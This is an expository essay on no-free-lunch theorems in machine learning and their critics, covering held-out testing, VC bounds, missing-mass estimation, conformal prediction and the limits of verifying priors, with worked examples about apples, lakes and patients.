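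B beats A on 182 functions and loses on only 74, but A's average winning margin is 0.57, compared with 0.23 for B. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, claims that there are "as many" functions favouring one learner as the other, and he puts the phrase in quotation marks because he weights each win by its size. He admits that functions on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to produce in practice, and that he can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer it. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, nevertheless used numerical examples to show that cross-validation, which many had thought exempt, is subject to the same limits as other methods.

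A and B have the same average error but different worst cases. A's largest error in the table is 5/7, while B's is 1. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that cross-validation may do better than anti-cross-validation when one compares worst cases, and in 2020 he speculated that such differences might one day explain why people are right to use cross-validation. The table gives some reason for caution about that explanation. A learner that tosses a coin for every untasted kind has an expected error of 1/2 under every function, and no learner can have a lower worst case, because every learner's average error is 1/2. Someone who cares only about the worst case should therefore prefer A to B, but should prefer the coin-tossing learner to either.

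### Which errors the theorem counts

All this assumes *zero-one loss*, which counts a prediction as either right or wrong. More generally, the theorem needs a loss function that Wolpert calls homogeneous, meaning that every guess has the same total loss when summed over all possible true values. Squared error is not homogeneous. Suppose a lake's depth could be any whole number of metres from 0 to 10. Averaged over these eleven values, the squared error of guessing 5 is 10, and that of guessing 10 is 35. A learner that always guesses 5 therefore does better on average than one that always guesses 10, even though neither has used any data.

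Wolpert's second 1996 paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, is about differences that hold without assumptions about the function. The 1995 working paper shows that these differences help little under squared error, because on average over functions, any algorithm does exactly as well as a "randomized" version of itself. In the lake example, under the uniform average, a guess of 5 has the same expected loss whatever the soundings were, so a learner could shuffle its guesses among the possible sets of soundings without raising its expected loss. The advantage of guessing 5 comes from knowing that depths lie between 0 and 10, not from the soundings.

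The philosopher Gerhard Schurz considers homogeneity too strong a requirement. In his reply to Wolpert, *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, he distinguishes the strong theorem from a weaker one that needs only a relaxed form of homogeneity. But the strong theorem applies in full to yes/no predictions scored as right or wrong.

### Is the average a prior?

The formula above gives all $2^N$ functions the same weight. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) objected in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that summing performance this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where every labelling of the untested cases is equally probable whatever the learner has seen. This is a factorial prior again, and all learners do equally badly under it because the observed cases carry no information about the untested ones.

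Giving every function equal weight is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. Of the vast number of functions of ten yes/no features, only 22 depend on at most one feature. Anyone who treats the equal weights as probabilities must therefore be almost certain that the true function is not one of those 22 simple rules.

Other weightings give the learners different average errors. Laplace's prior assumes that all the kinds share one unknown probability of being sweet, and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This gives equal weight to each possible number of sweet kinds from 0 to 8. With these weights, A's average error in the table is 2/7 and B's is 5/7. Wolpert's version with random outputs differs only in giving each kind a separate probability, so that the kinds are not linked.

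The result can hold even when not all functions are equally likely. Suppose we know that the number of sweet kinds is even, and give equal weight to the 128 functions that fit. After six tastings, each remaining kind is still as likely to be sweet as sour, so every learner's expected error is 1/2. After a seventh tasting, though, we can tell for certain whether the last kind is sweet. Rao and colleagues proved that performance balances out only if the distribution over functions has certain symmetries, and argued that there is no reason to expect those symmetries in advance.

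Wolpert accepted that the real world is probably not uniform, and that this is why some algorithms work better than others in practice. But according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he argued that a departure from uniformity could just as well favour algorithm B as algorithm A. If one averages over all possible distributions instead of all functions, the algorithms again perform equally well. He concluded that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true distribution suits it.

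The first half of this answer is correct, and the table illustrates it. Imagine a merchant who always stocks four sweet kinds and four sour ones. This world is very far from uniform, and in it A's error is 5/7 and B's is 2/7, the reverse of the result under Laplace's prior. Wolpert expresses the general point with a formula for a learner's expected error,

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\mathrm{err}(A, f),$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that $f$ is the true function. The learner determines one factor and the world the other. A learner does well if its errors are small where $P(f)$ is large, and knowing merely that $P(f)$ is not uniform gives no information about that.

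The second half is weaker, because averaging over distributions requires weights for them, and Wolpert makes those uniform too, so the same objection applies to them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that his critics accepted the burden of proof too readily. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which they then had to justify, when they could have asked Wolpert to justify his weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability that we face one learning problem rather than another. If $P(f)$ represents somebody's beliefs, it differs from person to person. Wolpert seems to have meant an objective chance, but he didn't explain what such a chance would be.

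An earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, makes a weaker claim than that all learners are equally good, and one that is easier to defend. Wolpert proved that reasoning alone cannot establish a connection between fitting the training data and predicting well beyond them, so anyone who relies on such a connection is assuming something about the physical universe. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he supported this at the time by remarking that one cannot rule out a completely random universe in advance. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert also denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution, and describes that distribution as a tool for deriving results about others.

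A person with no prior has no reason to weight the functions equally, and so no reason to call A and B equally good. They can list the functions on which A or B does better, as the table does, but have no basis for saying which of these functions are likely. This is enough for the first step of Lemm's argument, which requires only that training data alone determine nothing about untested cases.

### Versions without an average

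Another group of results is stated without weights. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, these results share the claim that for any learner whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it performs badly while another such learner performs well.

A version in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David concerns the error over all inputs, including those already seen. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a function for which its expected error is at least 1/4, while some other learner makes no errors. The proof uses a uniform average over all functions. On the unseen inputs, which are at least half of the total, the learner's average error is 1/2, so if all inputs are equally likely, its average error overall is at least 1/4. At least one function must give an error as high as the average, and a learner that always predicts that function makes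 no errors on it.

The successful competitor in this proof ignores the data and succeeds only because its fixed answer happens to be correct for this task. A learner that uses the data can also succeed, for example by picking the best-fitting function from a small class that happens to include the true one. The first learner's failure therefore does not show that the task was impossible.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, collects results of this kind for learners that predict each digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones from the digits before it. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. Every learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the first one fails. For example, a learner that always predicts the opposite of the original makes finitely many errors only if the original is wrong from some point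 on.

For every learner there is also a strictly better one. If the learner fails on some sequence, an improved learner can predict that sequence for as long as the digits match it, and copy the original learner's predictions once they stop matching. It succeeds wherever the original did, and on one more sequence. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had used this construction to argue that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine. For a given machine, Putnam constructed a regularity that the machine cannot learn. One can do this by making each digit the opposite of the machine's prediction. He then pointed out that someone could build a second machine that could learn everything the first can and this regularity too.

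Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that such improvements contradict the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent. In Belot's setting, some learners are better than others, without any assumption about which sequence will occur. But every learner can be improved on in this way, so there is no best learner.

Belot also shows that failures are far more common than successes. Once a learner has made its last error, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence on which it succeeds is therefore determined by a finite beginning, and there are only as many finite beginnings as whole numbers. There are more infinite sequences than whole numbers, in the sense that no numbered list can contain them all.

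A learner can succeed on many more sequences if we allow it infinitely many errors, provided that they become ever rarer. Belot then uses a topological standard to compare the size of the set of sequences on which the learner succeeds with the size of the set on which it fails. He explains this standard with a game in which two players take turns to extend a sequence by as many digits as they like, and the second player tries to make the learner fail. The second player can always win, for example by adding digits that contradict the learner's predictions at each turn until at least half of its predictions so far are wrong.

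A kind of sequence can be "common" in this topological sense and still be improbable. Sequences in which the share of ones approaches one half are extremely rare by the same standard, yet tossing a fair coin for ever produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's results show that every learner has a very large range of possible failures, but not how likely those failures are.

### Learners that take a model as input

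Sterkenburg and Grünwald's further objection also applies to the versions without an average. The theorems concern *data-only* learners, which turn training data into predictions with no other input. Many standard algorithms are *model-dependent*, meaning that they also need a model, which may be a hypothesis class or a prior distribution. By supplying the model, the user chooses the inductive bias afresh for each problem.

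Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, the rule of picking the classifier in a given hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and someone draws $n$ training cases independently from the same distribution as the test cases, then

$$\text{expected error of the chosen classifier} \;\le\; \text{lowest error in } \mathcal{F} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

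For a million classifiers and 10,000 training cases, the last term is about 0.026, so the learner can expect to come within 2.6 percentage points of the best classifier in the class, whatever the unknown function is. The opposite rule, picking the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst one. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the best candidate algorithm, and anti-cross-validation has one relative to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the standard methods are no better justified than their opposites.

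This guarantee is consistent with the theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer, by which both rules have an average error of 1/2. They appear to conflict partly because the guarantee concerns error on all cases and the theorem only error on unseen ones, but the two errors are almost the same when there are many possible inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the rest of the apparent conflict by considering how accurate the classifiers in the class are under the uniform average. With 40 yes/no features there are about a trillion kinds of case, and a typical function disagrees with any classifier chosen beforehand on almost exactly half of them. Even the best of a million such classifiers would usually be wrong on more than 49.999 per cent. Picking the best classifier therefore gives predictions as useless as picking the worst.

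Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind fix the unknown function and average over the training sets one might have drawn, whereas a real learner has one training set and does not know the function. Suppose someone tastes 20 different kinds of apple out of the trillion and finds them all sweet. If every function is equally probable, the chance of this is about one in a million, and the next kind is still as likely to be sour as sweet. The guarantee remains true, because it allows for rare misleading samples. How likely this sample is to be one of them depends on how probable it was beforehand that most kinds are sweet, which the guarantee does not specify. So Wolpert is right that a good fit, a small class and a large sample do not by themselves make a low error on unseen cases probable.

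A model-relative guarantee justifies a choice of method only after someone has chosen the model. If a doctor has reason to believe that some rule in a given class predicts a disease well, they have reason to pick the rule in that class that best fits past patients. But if the best rule in the class is wrong for 45 per cent of patients, the guarantee limits the expected error to about 48 per cent, which is useless. Once the doctor has chosen a class, the algorithm and the class together form a data-only learner, so the no-free-lunch theorems still apply.

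Method and model are also harder to separate for some important learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention neural networks, which can represent practically any function, so the hypothesis class excludes almost nothing. Training selects one solution from a huge number that fit the data equally well. Much of the inductive bias therefore lies in the training procedure, and one cannot justify that procedure relative to a bias the user supplied separately.

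Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have answered Hume. They follow philosophers such as Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that this doesn't imply they all need the same one. A doctor relies on assumptions about a disease, and someone measuring the depth of a lake relies on assumptions about lake beds, but neither has to defend the claim that nature is uniform. Each particular assumption still needs support, and if that support comes from earlier inferences, those relied on assumptions too. Samir Okasha, whom they also discuss, finds this regress less troubling than relying on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave the matter open. Replacing one general assumption with particular ones still helps with Lemm's question, because someone could at least try to use a rope to check a claim about the slopes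 of one lake bed.

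## What random sampling provides without knowledge of the function

Drawing test cases at random lets someone who knows nothing about a function estimate how often a set of predictions about it is wrong. Suppose a surveyor has charted the depth of an entire lake by some method, perhaps guessing. She picks 1,000 positions on the surface at random, measures the depth at each, and finds the chart wrong by more than a metre at 50 of them. She can be fairly confident that the chart is wrong by more than a metre on less than 9 per cent of the surface. This conclusion doesn't require a smoothness bound, and would hold equally well if the lake bed were full of cliffs.

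### The held-out test

The chart is wrong on some fixed share $e$ of the surface, so a position drawn at random falls in the wrong part with probability $e$, whatever that part's shape. Counting the chart's errors at random positions is therefore like counting heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability $e$. We then only need to work out how far the observed share of errors $\hat e$ may lie from $e$.

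The statistician Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963. For $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1, the one-sided form of his inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives

$$P(e - \hat e \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

where the $e$ on the right is the base of natural logarithms. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, which is 0.039 for $n = 1{,}000$. The surveyor observed an error rate of 5 per cent, so her upper limit is 8.9 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence describes her procedure: if many surveyors followed it, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below the true error rate. To halve the margin she would need four times as many soundings.

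In machine learning this is the held-out test, where people set some cases aside before training and use them to score the finished predictor. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the number of dimensions. With ten quantities per patient, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 everywhere under a smoothness bound took almost 10 million measurements. A thousand patients are enough to learn a predictor's error rate to within 3.9 percentage points. Unlike the grid of measurements, though, the test gives a guarantee only for the average over patients, not for each one.

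The test also depends on four conditions. The predictor must be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. If the surveyor corrects her chart at the 50 bad positions, it will be right at all 1,000 but hardly more accurate elsewhere. The test cases must come from the distribution in which people will use the predictor, so a test at one hospital gives no bound on the error rate at another. The cases must also be independent, since a hundred soundings around each of ten buoys give much less information than 1,000 scattered ones. Finally, the loss on each case must have a known limit.

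### Why the loss needs a limit

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that without some such limit, random samples give no useful confidence interval even for a mean. For example, suppose an insurer's last 1,000 claims averaged 2,000 euros, but one claim in 100,000 is for a billion euros. These rare claims add 10,000 euros to the true average, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. If they were for a trillion euros each, they would add 10 million euros, and the sample would be no more likely to contain one.

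Any finite upper limit that the insurer computes is therefore too low for some distribution that would almost always have produced the same data. We can bring the two distributions as close together as we like by making the huge claim rarer and larger, so a procedure that is right 95 per cent of the time under every distribution with a finite mean must answer "infinity" at least 95 per cent of the time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses the same construction and adds that no number of samples can rule out such an event. Likewise, according to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), unless we know a limit on the variance or a similar quantity, no test of whether a mean is zero detects a nonzero mean more often than it is allowed to raise false alarms.

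Recent work has not removed the need for an assumption. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) says that, besides non-negative values, the classical bounds require a known range, a known limit on the variance, or a condition on how rare large values are. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) analyses a method that relies on a known range. For data between 0 and 1, the method's lower limit on the mean relies on no value being below 0, and its upper limit relies on no value being above 1. Someone worried about large losses wants the upper limit, and so needs to know the largest possible loss.

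Scoring each prediction as right or wrong fixes the range of scores at 0 to 1. The surveyor did this when she counted errors of more than a metre, but her count treats an error of 2 metres the same as one of 200 metres. An instrument with a limited scale also limits the range.

### Errors on inputs that nobody has seen

A low average error can hide poor performance on cases that did not appear in the training data. Suppose a program diagnoses patients from a few yes/no symptoms, and 88 per cent of patients have a combination of symptoms that occurred in the training data. The other 12 per cent have a new combination. If the program's overall error is 5 per cent, all its errors could be among the new combinations, where its error rate would be 0.05/0.12, or about 42 per cent.

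If the symptoms determine the disease, a program could memorise the diagnosis for every combination in the training data and toss a coin for the rest. Its overall error would be 6 per cent. A program that does not generalise at all can therefore do well on a random test.

Scoring the new combinations separately solves this. Among 1,000 random test patients, about 120 will have a new combination, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 11 percentage points for those 120. Random sampling can therefore measure off-training-set error too. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all functions and do not rule out testing predictions of a particular one.

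One can also estimate the probability of a new combination, called the *missing mass*, without any test patients. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method, which McAllester and Ortiz date to the 1940s, that estimates it as the share of training cases whose input occurs exactly once. If 120 of 1,000 patients have a combination that no other patient has, the estimated missing mass is 12 per cent. This works because a patient taken out of the data has a combination that is new to the other 999 exactly when it occurred once. The share of such patients therefore estimates how often the next patient will have a new combination.

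McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derive a confidence interval for the missing mass from this count. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good-Turing estimate's expected squared error is at most about $0.61/n$ for $n$ cases, so with 1,000 cases the estimate is typically off by 2.5 percentage points or less.

That is accurate enough when the missing mass is 12 per cent, but too imprecise to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that for every estimator there is a distribution under which its proportional error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. Ayed (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, gives a simpler proof and notes that the Good–Turing estimate succeeds if the frequencies of rare inputs fall off roughly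 as a power law, but assuming this requires a prior about inputs that mostly have not occurred yet.

### When the two error rates nearly agree

The gap between overall error and off-training-set error is large only when many new cases repeat old ones. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) turned this into a bound in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*. They show that the two error rates differ by at most the probability that a new case repeats a training input, and they limit that probability by counting repetitions within the training data. If almost no input occurs twice in a large sample, the inputs in the sample can account for only a little of the total probability. Similarly, a person who met 500 random inhabitants of another planet, no two with the same birthday, could infer that the planet's year is very long.

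Roos and colleagues computed this bound, at 95 per cent confidence, for 17 data sets from a public collection that machine-learning researchers often use. Five of them show the range:

| Data set | Cases | Repeated inputs | Largest difference between the error rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 9.6 |
| Housing | 506 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 35.1 |
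| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 65.0 |

The bound on the difference between overall error and error on unseen cases was below 17 percentage points for 11 of the 17 data sets, but above 50 for four, where it is of little use. It holds for all predictors at once, however complicated they are. Roos and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are valid but that people have drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from them, since adding the bound to any guarantee about overall error gives a guarantee about unseen cases. That is correct, but it still has to be shown that the overall error is low.

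In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, Baxter (1999) accepted off-training-set error as a reasonable measure for a single training set, but objected to averaging it over all training sets, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Excluding the training inputs makes the test distribution depend on which training set was drawn, and he considered this too hard a target for a learner. If the test distribution is instead the same for all training sets, the theorem requires that no input that can occur in training can occur in testing. Baxter compared this with training a program on handwritten characters and testing it on faces.

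He also argued that the pessimistic conclusion fails for very large input spaces, because repeats remain possible there, though very rare. This part of his argument is weak, because the two error rates are almost equal when repeats are so rare. With a trillion equally likely inputs and 10,000 training cases, the probability that a new case repeats an old one is at most one in 100 million. The main question is still how much weight the average over functions deserves.

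### Choosing a predictor with the same data

A learner usually picks its predictor because it fits the training data, so the training error is no longer a fair test of how well the predictor will do on new data. Suppose 1,024 people each toss a coin to label ten apples sweet or sour. On average, one of them will get all ten right. If we then pick that person as our predictor, the training error is zero, but the expected error on the next apple is 1/2.

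To trust training error, we need a margin that holds for every predictor in the hypothesis class at once. For a finite class $\mathcal F$, adding up each predictor's chance of a misleading sample gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(20|\mathcal F|)/(2n)}$, similar to the one in the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. With 1,000 cases and a million predictors, the margin is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a single predictor.

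For infinite classes this sum is useless. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found that we can instead count the different ways the class can label a finite set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a predictor for every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of predictors that divide a plane with a straight line and label one side "sweet" can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so its VC dimension is 3. With $d$ quantities instead of two, the VC dimension of such divisions is $d + 1$ (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*).

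If the VC dimension is a finite number $v$, the number of labellings of $n$ inputs eventually grows only like $n^v$, far more slowly than the $2^n$ that are possible. One standard form of the resulting bound is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every predictor in the class has

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(v \ln\frac{2en}{v} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

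For ten quantities $v$ is 11, and at 95 per cent confidence the last term is 28 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 3.4 for a million. (Sharper versions exist.)

This bound holds whatever the unknown function is, because the class restricts the predictors the learner considers, not the function. If no straight division separates the sick from the healthy, every predictor in the class will have a high error, and with enough data the training error will be high too. A learner who chooses an unsuitable class will therefore at least find out that it is unsuitable. But the class must be restricted in some way. Mitchell's learner without a bias admits every function, so its class shatters every set of inputs and the bound never applies, however many cases the learner sees. Lemm likewise remarks that such theorems hold only where somebody has already restricted the hypotheses.

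### Learning anything in the end

A learner is *universally consistent* if its error approaches the lowest possible under every distribution as data accumulate. In 1977 Charles Stone showed that a very simple method can achieve this by labelling each new case by a majority vote among its $k$ nearest training cases. The number $k$ has to grow with the number of training cases, but more slowly. Because universal consistency describes what happens in the limit of unlimited data, it does not show that a learner can do without a prior when data are finite.

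Luc Devroye showed in 1982 how little random sampling guarantees from a finite sample without knowledge of the function. Suppose a million training cases are drawn from a billion equally likely kinds, each with a fixed binary label. The next case has a probability of at least 0.999 of being a kind not seen in training. By the averaging argument in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, every learner therefore has an error of at least 0.4995 on some labelling, even though a perfect predictor exists. With more kinds, the same argument applies to any sample size and brings the error as close to 1/2 as we like.

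For any learner and any sequence of error rates that starts low enough and declines to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution under which perfect prediction is possible but the learner's expected error doesn't fall below that sequence at any sample size. So without assumptions about the distribution, nobody can calculate in advance how much data a universally consistent learner will need to reach a low error rate. Researchers can still train the learner on the data they have and use 1,000 fresh cases to check whether its error is low yet.

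### Guarantees for individual cases

A patient wants to know how reliable a prediction is for them, not just on average. *Conformal prediction* comes close to offering this with very few assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a version that splits the data in two. Suppose we want to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and we have data on 2,000 earlier patients. We fit any model to 1,000 of them and record the size of its errors on the other 1,000. For a new patient, we report the model's prediction, plus or minus the 951st smallest of these errors.

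If the new patient comes from the same distribution, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks among all the errors. The interval therefore has at least a 95 per cent probability of containing the true result. This holds even for a terrible model, though its intervals will be very wide. The guarantee depends only on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable. This is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling.

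But the 95 per cent is still an average over patients. Barber and colleagues note that the doctor's intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95 per cent of the time for older ones. They report an earlier result by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman about methods that guarantee 95 per cent for each patient's exact characteristics, under every distribution. If those characteristics include continuous quantities such as weight, the intervals must have infinite expected length for almost every patient. The data contain nobody with exactly the same weight, and without a smoothness assumption the response might jump at that point. A doctor could meet the requirement without telling patients anything useful, by answering "any change is possible" for a random 95 per cent of them and giving the rest an empty interval.

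Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. Intervals that cover 99.5 per cent of patients overall provide this, because even if all the misses fall in a group containing a tenth of patients, they make up only 5 per cent of that group. These intervals can be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every such group.

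A doctor can do better by naming the groups in advance, for instance by dividing patients by age and sex. For a richer collection of groups, the result depends on the collection's VC dimension. If this is small compared with the number of patients, a variant of the conformal method comes close to the best intervals of its type. If it is more than about twice the number of patients, and almost every set of that many points can be shattered, the intervals must again be as wide as when the guarantee covers all groups.

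If we want a separate guarantee for each group of patients, each group needs its own data. The conformal method gives a finite interval at the 95 per cent level only if the group contains at least 19 patients besides those used to fit the model. If we divide each of ten quantities into five ranges, there are almost 10 million groups, and we would need about 186 million patients. We therefore face Lemm's count again whenever we want a guarantee for each kind of case and have no prior that links the kinds.

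*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reports similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome of patients with given characteristics. It also describes later attempts to get closer to individual guarantees. One, by Yao Zhang and Emmanuel Candès, approximates such a guarantee by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions. Others make the guarantee hold for the doctor's particular training set, but still average over new patients.

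### Judging an algorithm instead of one predictor

A held-out test of a diagnostic program supports the claim that the program diagnoses well, but not the claim that the learning algorithm behind it produces good diagnostic programs. Someone who publishes an algorithm for others to use needs to establish the second claim. Luo and Barber (2024) examine how much data that takes in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*.

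Luo and Barber allow the tester to run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, but not to analyse how it works. If the loss has no limit, no such test detects a good algorithm more often than its permitted rate of false alarms. If the loss is limited, how often a test can detect a good algorithm depends on the ratio of $N$, the number of cases available, to $n$, the size of the training sets for which the tester wants to judge the algorithm. In one of their examples, an algorithm never errs on a task with two equally common labels. If the tester has only $n + 1$ cases, a test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms will confirm that this algorithm beats guessing only about 10 per cent of the time.

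An algorithm might work perfectly unless its training set contains a certain very rare kind of case, which makes the resulting predictor wrong about everything. If one in ten training sets of size $n$ contains such a case, the algorithm's average error is 10 per cent. A tester with $N$ cases has none of this kind with probability $0.9^{N/n}$, and then the algorithm looks perfect. This probability falls below 5 per cent only when $N$ is more than 28 times $n$. Showing that an algorithm has an average error below 10 per cent when it trains on 10,000 cases therefore takes about 290,000 cases, even if it never makes a mistake. Inventing training sets does not help, because there are infinitely many possible cases and the tester doesn't know which kind to include.

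Luo and Barber show that when errors count as 0 or 1, a simple test of a learning algorithm is nearly the best possible. The test splits the data into separate batches, trains the algorithm on each, and tries each resulting predictor on one further case. Cross-validation and other ways of reusing the data cannot do much better unless we assume something about the algorithm or the data.

A natural assumption is *stability*, meaning that removing one training case changes the algorithm's losses only slightly on average. Luo and Barber found that stability helps only if it is so strong that all training sets of a given size lead to predictors with almost the same error, in which case testing one predictor is enough. Byol Kim and Barber had earlier found similar limits on confirming stability by experiment. The same problem arises in comparing two algorithms.

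### Randomising as a way to make an assumption true

The guarantees above need no knowledge of the function, but they assume that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution. This assumption is a prior in the broad sense, since the training cases alone do not establish it. Unlike a smoothness bound, it concerns how cases are selected rather than how their outputs are related. If the surveyor had measured only where the water was calm, she could have inferred nothing reliable about the rest of the lake from her 1,000 depths.

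She made the assumption true by holding a lottery. Because the lottery supplied the randomness, the lake's depths could be in any arrangement. She only had to trust that the numbers she drew were unrelated to the lake bed, and she could arrange and inspect the lottery to make sure of this. Baxter observes that people usually make the training and test distributions match where they can.

With this assumption, unlike in Lemm's argument, the number of soundings she needs doesn't depend on how many positions she has not sounded. But she learns only about shares of the surface. There is a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 soundings miss a pit covering a thousandth of the lake, and she can't say whether there is one at the 120-metre mark.

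Random sampling is not always possible. A doctor with a complete list of this year's patients can draw 1,000 of them at random and estimate how well a diagnostic program works for the whole list. But nobody can sample today from the patients who will fall ill next year. To apply the result to them, the doctor has to assume that they will resemble this year's patients, and must support that assumption with something other than the sample.

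## How many measurements it takes to verify a prior

Lemm claims in the fourth step that checking a prior takes as many measurements as there are untested cases. This is correct if the prior has to hold for every input. If we can accept a small share of exceptions, a few hundred measurements are sometimes enough, however many inputs there are.

### Counting the links

Suppose a function $h$ has $N$ possible inputs and we have measured it at one of them, $x_1$. Linking the other values to this one means bounding the $N - 1$ differences $h(x_i) - h(x_1)$, as Lemm observes in *A priori information and a posteriori control*. Since we already know $h(x_1)$, checking each bound means measuring $h(x_i)$. Verifying the whole prior therefore takes a measurement at each of the $N - 1 $ remaining inputs, which leaves no values to predict.

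Linking each input to its neighbour instead of to $x_1$ doesn't reduce the number of links needed. A link can join at most two separate groups of inputs into one, so connecting $N$ inputs takes at least $N - 1$ links. For the lake's 201 positions, that is 200 links.

A Gaussian process prior requires even more numbers, because it needs a mean for every input and a covariance for every pair. For the lake, that is 201 means and 20,301 covariances, counting the variances. These numbers describe how depths vary across all the lakes possible under the prior, and a complete survey of one lake is only one draw from that distribution.

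Lemm's count assumes that each measurement concerns one input, so it doesn't apply where an instrument can test every input at once. For example, two boats could tow a taut wire across the lake one metre below the surface, and if it caught on nothing, they would have ruled out shallow rocks at every position. A doctor has no such instrument, because finding out how a patient responds to a drug means treating that patient.

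### A spike at an unknown input

No procedure, however clever, can verify a prior without checking each link. A function that is 1 at one unknown input and 0 everywhere else breaks every smoothness bound that requires values at neighbouring inputs to differ by less than 1. The function that is 0 everywhere satisfies all these bounds, so any procedure that verifies one must be able to tell the two functions apart.

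Suppose the spike is equally likely to be at any of the $N$ inputs. Each measurement that returns zero rules out one input and leaves the rest equally likely, so the searcher can choose the list of inputs in advance without reducing the chance of success. A list of $q$ different inputs includes the spike with probability $q/N$. Finding it with probability $p$ therefore takes about $pN$ measurements, or 950,000 for a million inputs and a probability of 95 per cent. Choosing the list at random does not help, since every list of $q$ different inputs has the same chance of including the spike.

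Knowing more about the function can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed for verification. The rower measured depths of 3 metres at the 20-metre mark and 6 metres at the 60-metre mark. If the bed only descends between those marks, no two positions between them differ in depth by more than 3 metres, and the rower needs no more soundings to confirm this. But the assumption that the bed only descends is also a claim about every position between the marks, and someone would have to verify it.

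### Refuting a bound without confirming it

The steepest slope between any two of the five soundings is 3 metres in 40, or 0.075, so the soundings rule out every bound on the lake bed's slope with $L$ below 0.075. Bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 10 are all consistent with the soundings.

More measurements can raise the lower limit on $L$, but they never supply an upper limit, because a function that fits all of them could still have an arbitrarily steep spike between two measured points. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on $L$ without sampling every input, although a lower confidence bound is feasible. It suggests using this lower bound as an estimate of $L$, and lowering the confidence level to make overestimates more frequent. This allows for noise in the measurements, but it doesn't protect against a spike where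 nobody measured.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in statistics. A sample can justify 95 per cent confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but in general it cannot justify the claim that there are at most three, because adding a tiny fourth peak changes the distribution too little to show up in the sample. Donoho's procedure reports the smallest number of peaks among all the distributions close enough to the sample to be plausible. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* explains that, for a similar reason, an arbitrary unknown curve usually has no informative confidence band. Statisticians first have to assume some restriction on the curve, such as a limit on its slope.

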